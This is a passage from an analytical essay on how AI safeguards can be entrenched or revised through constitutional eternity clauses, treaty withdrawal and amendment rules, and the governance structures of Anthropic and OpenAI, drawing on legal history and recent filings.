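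In a 2009 ruling on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, Germany's Constitutional Court also used Article 79(3) to identify areas where the German parliament must keep substantial room to decide. The clause mentions none of these areas, which included criminal law, the use of military force, the main budget decisions, social policy and education.

Thomas Merrill argues in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018) that when the public cannot amend a text, judges may feel pressure to update it themselves. But if they overrule their own earlier decisions, people may start to doubt that they are following the law. The decisions therefore become hard to change too, which Merrill calls second-order unamendability. He suggests that when two laws apply to a case, courts should decide it under the one that legislators can amend more easily, and that they should interpret unamendable texts cautiously,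 in keeping with the status quo.

Suppose parliament let an AI system set the central bank's interest rates, and someone challenged this under an unamendable clause requiring "human control of government." Under Merrill's approach, the judges would first look for a statute on AI in central banking and decide the case under that if possible, so that parliament could respond by changing the statute. If they had to decide under the clause instead, their ruling on whether a committee that can switch the system off counts as human control would bind later parliaments, even if people learned that committees never dare to use the switch.

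Judges interpret ordinary constitutional clauses, but a supermajority can override their interpretation by amending the text. An eternity clause removes that remedy, and the vaguer its wording, the more power judges gain. More precise wording would limit that power, but an unamendable definition of an AI system would probably be outdated within years.

### The case against eternity clauses

Albert's main objection to eternity clauses is that they take away the people's power to define their own state. A statute with a supermajority clause limits elected representatives, but citizens could still override it by changing the constitution. An eternity clause leaves no lawful way to change the protected rule, even by unanimous vote. Albert compares it to handcuffs without a key. He accepts that it is useful to mark some principles as especially important, so he would make them harder to amend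 than the rest of the constitution, but still possible to amend.

Silvia Suteu argues in *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making* (2017) that these clauses, which scholars tend to treat as safeguards for democracy, come out of bargaining between the parties that are powerful when a country writes its constitution. Those parties can use them to protect their own positions or exclude rivals, and courts may later read them in ways that nobody expected. Albert's list includes unamendable monarchies and theocracies, so making a clause unamendable does not ensure that it protects democracy.

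Both criticisms apply to AI. The groups most able to influence an AI clause today are governments that want to use the technology, the companies that build it, and a fairly small number of safety organizations. A clause that lets only "responsible" developers train advanced systems might sound like a safety measure but permanently protect a few large companies from competition. Even sincere drafters would be guessing about machines that do not yet exist, and later voters could not correct those guesses.

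However, Albert's reasoning leaves room for one kind of eternity clause, a ban on amendments that permanently transfer final authority to an AI system. He objects to eternity clauses because he values popular choice, and such a transfer would end popular choice, since no later electorate could take the authority back.

Germany's constitution may already prohibit handing the government to an AI system. Article 79(3) protects the principle that state authority comes from the people, so a court would very likely strike down an amendment that made such a transfer. Greece's constitution also bases government on popular sovereignty, and it bars amendments to the country's form of government as a parliamentary republic. In these countries, a new eternity clause on AI would add little protection against an open transfer of power. It might help with gradual transfers, in which officials keep their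 titles but approve whatever the systems recommend, though judges would find these cases the hardest to decide.

### What to put in a constitution

A safeguard suits a constitution only if judges can apply it without expert knowledge of current AI systems and it would still make sense if the technology changed completely.

| Safeguard | Suited to a constitution? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Elected people keep final authority over government | Yes | Courts have long experience with questions of who holds power |
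| A human official answers for each decision that affects a person's rights | Yes | Courts already review officials' decisions |
| The state must protect people from AI catastrophe | Partly | Courts can recognize complete inaction but not easily judge how much protection is enough |
| Developers must use a particular test method | No | Test methods change with each generation of models |
| The law covers models above a set amount of compute | No | More efficient training makes the number outdated |

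Human control of government is the rule best suited to constitutional entrenchment. Komaitis's requirement that humans stay accountable for automated decisions also belongs in a constitution, because it restricts the state, which is what constitutions mainly do. A clause on human control should name the key powers it covers, such as commanding the armed forces, passing laws, judging criminal cases and running elections. Otherwise judges would have to compile the list themselves, as Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did when it ruled on the Lisbon Treaty.

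A duty to prevent catastrophe is harder to enforce, although Germany has a comparable clause. Article 20a of the Basic Law, added in 1994, requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly out of responsibility toward future generations. In its 2021 ruling on Germany's climate law, the Constitutional Court did not find that the government had broken its duty to protect people from climate change, and it gave the legislature wide discretion over how much protection to provide. The court faulted the law only for postponing emissions cuts, and the Bundestag passed a stronger one within months.

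In that ruling, the judges could compare the government's plans with scientists' estimates of how much carbon the world could still emit without exceeding the temperature limit set in German law. Nobody can calculate an equivalent budget for AI risk. A court enforcing a duty to prevent AI catastrophe could probably order a government with no testing program to create one, but it would struggle to decide whether testing before release should last 30 days or 90.

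A duty of this kind is still useful if it commits the state to act and leaves the means to ordinary legislation. It could require legislators to review the danger at fixed intervals and publish their reasons. Judges could check that they had done so without deciding whether their conclusions were right. The duty should remain amendable, as Article 20a is, because a later generation might have good reason to redefine the risk.

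Compute thresholds and test methods do not belong in a constitution. Germany needed a two-thirds majority to loosen its constitutional debt brake when its defense needs changed, and an AI threshold would need updating much more often. The Greek procedure would allow an update at most once every five years. If developers halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, a threshold would be about 180 times too high by the time parliament could change it.

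## Treaties and the right to withdraw

Voters can change even a rigid constitution if enough of them agree. A treaty also commits a country to other governments, and electing a new majority does not cancel those commitments. But most treaties let a member leave on a few months' notice, and in the United States the president can usually give that notice alone.

### How a treaty binds a later majority

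A treaty binds a state even after its government changes. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires countries to keep their treaties in good faith and bars them from using domestic law as an excuse for breaking them. Suppose the United States and China agreed to test every frontier model before release, and a later Congress repealed the American testing law. American courts would follow the newer statute, so developers could stop testing. But the United States would be in breach of the treaty, and China could lawfully suspend its own tests in response.

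That response would be the main practical drawback. China would have held back its own developers because it relied on the American promise, and would have little reason to continue. A majority that abandons a treaty may therefore lose the protection it got from other countries' restraint, a loss it would not face by repealing a domestic safety rule.

Helfer (2005) adds in *Exiting Treaties* that a departing state loses its voice in the treaty's institutions, may damage its reputation and can face sanctions. Drafters still have good reasons to allow exit, because governments join more readily, and may promise more, if they can leave a bad bargain. But if leaving is too easy, members invest less in complying because they expect others to quit. If it is too hard, governments may refuse to join or cheat.

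### Withdrawal clauses

Arms control treaties typically let a member leave without anyone's consent if the member itself decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests."

| Treaty | Subject | Notice required | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons | Three months | North Korea, 2003 (disputed) |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Missile defenses | Six months | United States, 2002 |
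| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles | Six months | United States, 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Surveillance flights | Six months | United States, 2020; Russia, 2021 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Greenhouse gas emissions | One year, after the first three years | United States, 2020 and 2026 |

North Korea gave notice under the NPT in March 1993 and suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of notice remained. Many members do not accept the withdrawal, and the United States treats North Korea as still bound and in violation, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). The legal dispute did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006, or the UN Security Council from imposing sanctions on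 it. No other country has left the NPT.

The American withdrawals were lawful, but after each one Russia also dropped treaty commitments. President George W. Bush said the ABM Treaty kept the country from defending itself against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks." The day after he took the United States out, Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II, a separate treaty on nuclear warheads. The United States left the INF Treaty, accusing Russia of building a banned missile, and in 2025 Russia announced it would stop observing the treaty's limits. Russia also followed the United States out of Open Skies, which had let more than 30 countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory.

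A treaty with no withdrawal clause is the closest international equivalent of an eternity clause. Under the Vienna Convention, a member can withdraw from such a treaty unilaterally only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* describes how North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN Secretary-General's view was that North Korea needed the consent of every other party. North Korea therefore remains a party, though this has done little to improve its citizens' civil rights.

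### Who decides to leave

In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it, but the Constitution does not say who can end one. When President Jimmy Carter terminated a defense treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether Carter had that power. Presidents have since withdrawn from other treaties without a Senate vote, including the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties.

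US treaties lack symmetric entrenchment because they are harder to join than to leave. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block an AI treaty, but once it is ratified, one president could withdraw from it. Supporters of an AI treaty should therefore want Congress to write the duties on companies into an ordinary statute, which would stay in force after a withdrawal until Congress repealed it.

Congress has tried to limit presidents' power to withdraw from treaties. A 2019 law required the government to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice that it was leaving the Open Skies Treaty. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department later called the requirement unconstitutional. A December 2023 law bars the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. It is unclear whether courts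 would enforce it.

Courts in some other countries have required parliament's approval for withdrawal from a treaty. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the government needed an act of Parliament before it could give notice of leaving the European Union. The same year, a South African court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government revoked its notice.

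The length of the notice period also affects who decides whether to withdraw. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave the Paris Agreement, but its three-year waiting period prevented him from giving notice until November 4, 2019. The exit took effect a year later, the day after the presidential election he lost, and Joe Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office. The waiting period was over when Trump returned in 2025, so the second exit took only a year. A treaty would need a four-year notice period to guarantee a presidential election before every American withdrawal.

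### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Members had left only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 percent. Still, withdrawals since 1975 averaged one every ten days, many more than legal scholars had assumed.

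Withdrawal does not seem to be becoming more common, at least from international organizations. Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization* reports 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, with no rise over the past 10 to 15 years. The United States has withdrawn often, though. The *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 cases since 1945 in which it withdrew support from an international agreement or organization.

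These low rates have the same limitation as the survival rates for ordinary laws. Many treaties are obscure, and some withdrawals are routine, as when a foreign ministry drops an outdated agreement or replaces it with a newer version. A treaty limiting frontier AI would resemble the ABM Treaty much more than a typical treaty, because it would require great powers to give up a possible military advantage. Helfer also found that members had left 14 percent of the treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949, a much higher share than for recent ones, and suggests that treaties may have a shelf life.

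### The Antarctic mining ban

The Madrid Protocol of 1991 bans all mining in Antarctica, and its drafters specified how later governments could lift the ban. The protocol took effect in January 1998. For its first 50 years, it can change only if all the consultative parties agree. These are the countries with a vote on Antarctic affairs, and there were 26 of them in 1991. From January 2048, any consultative party can call a review conference, and three conditions then apply to lifting the ban:

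1. A majority of all the parties must vote for the change, including three-quarters of the original 26.
2. Three-quarters of the current consultative parties must ratify it, including every one of the original 26.
3. The change must include a binding set of rules for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what terms.

The ban continues indefinitely unless governments meet these conditions, although people often say that it expires in 2048. Any of the original 26 can still block a change by refusing to ratify it, but if a conference adopts an amendment that has not taken effect within three years, any party may leave on two years' notice. A government that wanted to leave this way in order to mine would first have to win the conference vote, and could not leave before 2053.

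The third condition is the most useful for AI. Governments that wanted to end a ban on some type of AI system would first have to agree on what replaces it. If talks failed, the ban would stay, so delay would favor caution. The 50-year wait would be a poor model for AI. Nobody was mining Antarctica when the ban began, and waiting has done little harm so far, but a ban on advanced AI might do a great deal of harm within five years.

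### The Chemical Weapons Convention's two procedures

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in 1997, has a separate procedure for changing technical details. To amend its core duties, a third of the members must first support holding a conference. A majority of all members must then vote for the amendment with none against, and every member that voted for it must ratify it. Members have never amended the core duties.

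The lists of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection are in an annex, which is easier to change. Any member can propose a change. The Executive Council, a group of 41 member governments, has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days later, so an uncontested update takes about a year. If a member objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if necessary.

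Members first updated the lists after attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England in March 2018 with a Novichok nerve agent. The conference added Novichok agents to the strictest list in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Novichok weapons were already illegal because the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, listed or not. The lists mainly determine what members must report and what inspectors may check.

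An AI treaty could use the same division, with a core ban defined by purpose or effect and compute thresholds in an annex. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls by almost two-thirds during a year-long update to the annex. Drafters could allow for that by setting the threshold well below the level they consider dangerous. The division would fail if the core ban applied only to models above the threshold, because an outdated threshold would then exempt dangerous systems.

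### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or private companies use AI. It also requires them to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban, but leaves the decision to them. The treaty sets no limits on training frontier models.

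The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is easier to leave than to amend. A party can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and its withdrawal takes effect a little over three months after it gives notice. The parties meet periodically to consider amendments, but an amendment needs approval from the Council's Committee of Ministers and then acceptance by every party.

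The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, but only one ratification, by the European Union in May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members.

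The treaty's strongest provision for entrenchment is Article 5, which requires governments to ensure that nobody uses AI systems to undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers or the independence of judges. These protections keep other rules correctable. But a government that wanted to use AI against its own courts could give notice and leave the treaty in about four months.

### MIRI's draft agreement

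The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, proposes much stricter rules in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would forbid any AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. To keep AI well short of that capability, it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and restrict research that makes training more efficient.

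A new technical body would run the system under an Executive Council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could change a compute threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Requiring both approvals protects the threshold from a president who wants to loosen it, but also lets either government stop the other from tightening it. If researchers found a dangerous capability at 10²³ operations and one government refused to lower the threshold, the old one would return after 30 days. Letting an emergency tightening stand until both governments voted to end it would fix this.

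The Council would hold a review conference every three years, and all members could attend. But only the Council could adopt amendments. It would do so by consensus, and the amendments would bind every member. Under the CWC, by contrast, any member can defeat a change to the core duties.

The treaty would have no end date. A member could leave on 12 months' notice for the usual "extraordinary events," but would have to use that year to hand over or disable every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. After leaving, it could still face sanctions, cyberattacks or military strikes if others had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence.

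According to the notes to the draft, the chip requirement goes beyond anything in past withdrawal clauses. It would probably work against a small country, but nobody could easily make the United States or China surrender its chips. A stronger measure, also mentioned in the notes, would let each of the two countries permanently shut off the other's chip clusters. That would make withdrawal hard even for a superpower, but a false alarm or a hacker might also trigger a shutdown.

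Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the proposal in a conference volume in July and admitted that the political will for it does not yet exist. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that such will can appear suddenly, for example after a near miss.

### Proposals with a planned ending

Finke (2026) considers how a limit on AI should end. He reviewed major arms control and environmental treaties and found that none stated conditions under which the treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. His proposal assumes that the NATO countries and China cap the compute used to train a model. During the first five years, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The organization could not impose these conditions without its members' agreement.

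Finke's proposed treaty would let any member withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He chose that period because developers have built a frontier data center in about four months, and members would need time to respond if a country outside the treaty started building one. He would omit the right to withdraw if no country outside the treaty could catch up.

This arrangement is weakest if talks fail, because the cap would then end unless members agreed to a two-year extension. A government that wanted unlimited AI development would only have to reject every proposed condition and wait. Drafters could borrow the Antarctic rule and keep the cap in place until members agreed on a replacement. But then a government that benefited from the cap, perhaps because it was behind in AI and wanted its rivals to stay slow, could obstruct the talks instead. The default should depend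 on which of these governments the drafters consider the greater risk.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a joint international project with a monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence. The project would be modeled on Intelsat, which countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which its members replaced with permanent ones in 1973, after seeing how the arrangement worked. The proposal avoids locking in major decisions where possible. A temporary start is easier to correct, but the country that contributes the most technology would have great leverage when the members negotiated the permanent terms.

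### Distance from voters

Critics can object that treaties move decisions away from the people who live under them. Officials negotiate the text, often in private, and a legislature usually has to accept or reject it whole. Later voters can elect a government that will withdraw from the treaty, but they cannot amend it themselves. Under MIRI's draft, Americans who wanted a higher compute threshold would need the consent of the Chinese government, which does not face competitive elections. Voters in other countries would have less influence, since their governments could not vote on amendments.

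Advocates can reply that no national majority controls the danger on its own. If a laboratory in one country built a system that killed people everywhere, voters elsewhere could not have stopped it through domestic law. American voters have no say over Chinese laboratories, and voters in Kenya or New Zealand have no say over laboratories in either country. The all-affected principle, which Gosseries used against the authority of the dead, also supports giving these people some influence, and a treaty is the main lawful way to do so. A treaty can therefore extend their democratic control rather than reduce it.

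This reply is persuasive only for harms that cross borders. Colorado, for example, can correct a bad law on hiring algorithms without anyone else's help. The reply also depends on the countries able to cause the harm joining the treaty and letting others check their compliance. Without inspections, voters would give up control over their own policy in return for a promise they could not verify.

The reply doesn't justify every obstacle to leaving, either. One country's departure can lead others to abandon their limits, so in the earlier model a wrongful exit from an AI treaty would do more harm than the repeal of a domestic rule. But a right to withdraw is the only remedy a single country's voters have if the treaty proves mistaken and the other parties refuse to change it. A clause requiring a country's legislature to approve its withdrawal would slow an impulsive leader without removing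 that remedy. In the United States, such a clause would work best if the Senate made it a condition of ratification, though the courts might still refuse to enforce it against a president.

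## Trusts and foundations that control AI companies

A company can bind its future owners, as treaties and constitutions bind governments. Stockholders normally elect a company's directors, who hire and fire the chief executive, so investors who buy enough shares can change the company's purpose. To prevent this, a founder can give the power to choose directors to a trust or foundation whose members earn nothing when the share price rises.

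Voters did not approve these arrangements and cannot repeal them. Legislators can still regulate the company like any other, so a trust cannot exempt a developer from a testing law. But they do not choose the trustees, and replacing the trustees by statute would raise hard questions about property rights. The dead-hand objection is weak when made on behalf of investors, who knew the terms when they bought their shares. It is stronger when made on behalf of people whom the company's AI systems might harm, because they never agreed to those terms.

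A trust also binds only one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's share filing that the company will admit outside evaluators but will not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said this legal form was not enough because it allows directors to consider the public, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price, but the general public has no way to charge it for the risks it creates.

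Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the Trust's design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Its purpose, like the company's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The company must also warn the trustees before taking certain major steps.

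Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms, after consulting the chief executive and the directors. The first group included Paul Christiano, who had founded an AI alignment research organization. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only one of the original five still serving. The other current trustees are a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its written purpose has not changed, so the shift in the trustees' backgrounds shows how much depends on whom they choose.

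The Trust gained its power slowly. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a schedule under which the Trust would elect three of five directors by that November. Its appointees became a majority only on April 14, 2026, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes, though still within the four years Anthropic had allowed. One of them left the next month, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, another LessWrong post (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by stockholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break ties. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat.

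Even when the trustees have chosen a majority of the directors, they do not run the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the share filing, they have no authority over strategy or daily management. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes an opaque trust that can stop company decisions, but to stop the release of a dangerous model, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen or replace them with others who would stop it.

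### Who can overrule the trustees

The 2023 design allowed three ways of changing the Trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grew as the Trust gained power. Anthropic called this third route a "failsafe" and defended it by arguing that people rarely get something like this right on the first try.

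Critics worried that the failsafe left investors in charge. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported that under an earlier charter, a charter amendment that altered the Trust also needed the votes of 75 percent of the board. On a five-member board that meant four directors, so three chosen by the Trust could have blocked it. But the charter did not settle what stockholders could do under the separate, unpublished trust agreement. The charter that loops examined in October 2026 required the Trust's consent to turn Class T into ordinary stock and had no provision for stockholders to override the Trust, so any override had to be in the trust agreement.

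Anthropic's initial public offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and trading began on November 19, 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, at most 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
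| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' 50.1 percent of the vote lets them decide ordinary stockholder votes and elect every director the Trust does not, and issuing more shares cannot dilute it. A majority of the founders decides how to cast it, so four of the seven can control it today. If they cannot agree, it is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders lose this share once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days, so two people could control it if only three founders were left.

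The filing also changed who can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz reads it as letting the founders and employees do so together. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a plan for employee stock that would break ties on some corporate issues. Outside investors, who once had the power to overrule the Trust, can no longer win any general vote that the founders oppose.

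The people Anthropic's Trust most needs to check are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president and board chair. The trustees choose most of the directors who supervise them, but the Trust is a weaker check because both Amodeis have a say in whether to overrule the trustees. The listing rules also exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

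Advocates of the arrangement can reply that the founders care more about safety than a pension fund would, and that they cannot act alone if employees refuse. The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares, but they still have a financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg reports that each holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the sale. The fifth that each founder would keep would be worth more than $4 billion.

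The balance will shift again when the founders leave. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so trustees who pick their own successors would keep choosing most of the board indefinitely. KSL reports that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which make hostile takeovers harder. The filing also allows for the end of Class T, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." Investors would then elect the directors, but the company's public benefit purpose would still apply.

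### What the public benefit purpose requires

Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) argue that the filing gives the company wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. Directors must balance profit against the other interests, with no set order of priority.

Suppose a new model would bring in $10 billion but might help a few users build a weapon. Directors could release it, arguing that the money will pay for safety research and keep a careful company at the frontier, or hold it back, citing the danger. Either decision would probably comply with the charter. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed, disinterested balancing decision, as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it.

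Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly. She wondered whether competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, would lead the companies to rethink their guardrails. As an example of the duty's effect, the law professor Stavros Gadinis said Twitter's directors felt obliged to accept Elon Musk's high offer even if they doubted he was the right owner, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other factors.

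The charter's broad purpose has the advantage of containing no compute threshold or test method that could go out of date. But how well it works depends on the people who interpret it, and at Anthropic nearly all of them are insiders or were chosen by insiders or earlier trustees.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had authority over the change because they supervise charities. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

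OpenAI's reorganization took effect on October 28, 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26 percent of the company's stock and a right to more if the share price rises steeply. Anthropic's Trust has no comparable financial stake, although the foundation's directors do not personally own the stock. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

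Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding. OpenAI's commitments included the following:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not stockholders' profits.
- The committee that reviews safety belongs to the foundation, and it can order the company to halt the release of a model.
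- The committee's chair may observe the company's board but may not be a member of it.
- Within a year, the foundation's board must have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The first commitment is stricter than Anthropic's public benefit duty, which lets directors weigh profit even when safety is at stake. The committee's power to halt a release is also more direct than the Trust's power to choose directors. But when the reorganization took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The commitments require two separate directors, but they could be a small minority.

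The commitments can also change. A critic told Fortune (2026) in June that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price. The same article describes a paper that presents Anthropic's structure as the better model, even though a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could at that time terminate the Trust.

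### The firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power once, before the reorganization. On November 17, 2023, it fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The directors had clear legal authority and held no shares, as a designer of such a board would want. They lost because employees could threaten to leave, and a company of this kind is worth little without its staff. Many employees also had shares whose value depended on the outcome. A trust deed or charter cannot stop people from resigning, so a board without a financial stake needs some support among people who have one.

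Anthropic's employees could also threaten to resign en masse, as OpenAI's did, and they now have a formal role in overruling the Trust. That role might be an advantage, because an open vote under fixed rules is more orderly than a mass resignation. But it might also help staff defeat trustees who had good reasons for acting, particularly if those reasons were confidential. The OpenAI case does not show which is more likely, because people still dispute whether the board was right.

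### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it roughly $38 million, left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had turned a charity into a business for private gain. The judge refused to halt the reorganization while the case continued, and California's attorney general declined to join it. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted the finding. Musk said he would appeal.

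The verdict left the reorganization in place without settling whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to the public. Musk was also a poor representative of the public, since he owns a competing AI company. Few donors have both his motive and the money for such a large suit, so enforcing a charity's purpose usually depends on the attorney general.

### Changing, enforcing and correcting the arrangements

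| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the arrangement? | The trustees with others' agreement, or founders and employees together | The foundation's board, after notice to two attorneys general |
| Who can sue to uphold it? | The company and long-term stockholders with a large enough stake | The attorneys general, and in rare cases donors |
| What can the public do if it goes wrong? | Press for new laws | Press for new laws, or press the attorneys general to act |

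Under Delaware law, stockholders in both companies can also sue directors for failing to balance the public benefit against profit. They must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, 2 percent of Anthropic would cost $30 billion, so going public made such suits far easier to bring. But only investors can bring them, and a court would judge the directors by the lenient standard described above.

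Of the two arrangements, OpenAI's is slightly easier for voters to correct. Californians and Delawareans elect their attorneys general, who can investigate a charity, take it to court or refuse to approve a change. People in other states and countries can't vote for these officials, and an attorney general may have other priorities or want to keep a large employer in the state. Legal doctrines also let courts revise old charitable trusts whose purposes no longer make sense.

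Morley and colleagues do not mention any public official among those who can enforce Anthropic's Trust. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse, but shutting down a company is a drastic response to trustees who have stopped doing their job. Citizens who thought the trustees had become too timid, or too close to the founders, would have to persuade legislators to regulate the company directly.

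A legislature could give the public more control without rewriting either arrangement. It could let an attorney general sue to enforce a frontier developer's stated public purpose, as charity law already allows for the OpenAI Foundation. It could also require developers to publish the agreements that determine who controls them. In October, loops urged Anthropic to do this voluntarily, arguing that the public has an interest in knowing who governs increasingly capable AI systems.

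## Cy-près and the rule against perpetuities as models for revision

A trust can outlast everyone who knew its founder, so judges and legislators have spent centuries deciding how long a founder's instructions should bind. The common law's first limit was the rule against perpetuities, which restricts how far into the future an owner can control who receives property. The rule did not apply to charities, and for them judges developed cy-près, a doctrine under which a court redirects a charitable trust when nobody can sensibly carry out its original purpose. The name shortens a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible."

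### Turgot and Mill on perpetual foundations

Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, later France's finance minister, wrote the article on foundations for the *Encyclopédie* in 1757. He argued that a society's needs change in ways no founder can foresee. The Crusades had produced many foundations that lost their use when the wars ended, and Europe was still covered with leper hospitals long after leprosy had nearly disappeared. Such institutions survived because somebody always made a living from them and officials were slow to agree on a replacement. If everyone who ever lived had kept a tomb, he wrote, the living would have had to knock the tombs down to find land to farm. He concluded that a government may redirect an old foundation's money or abolish the foundation.

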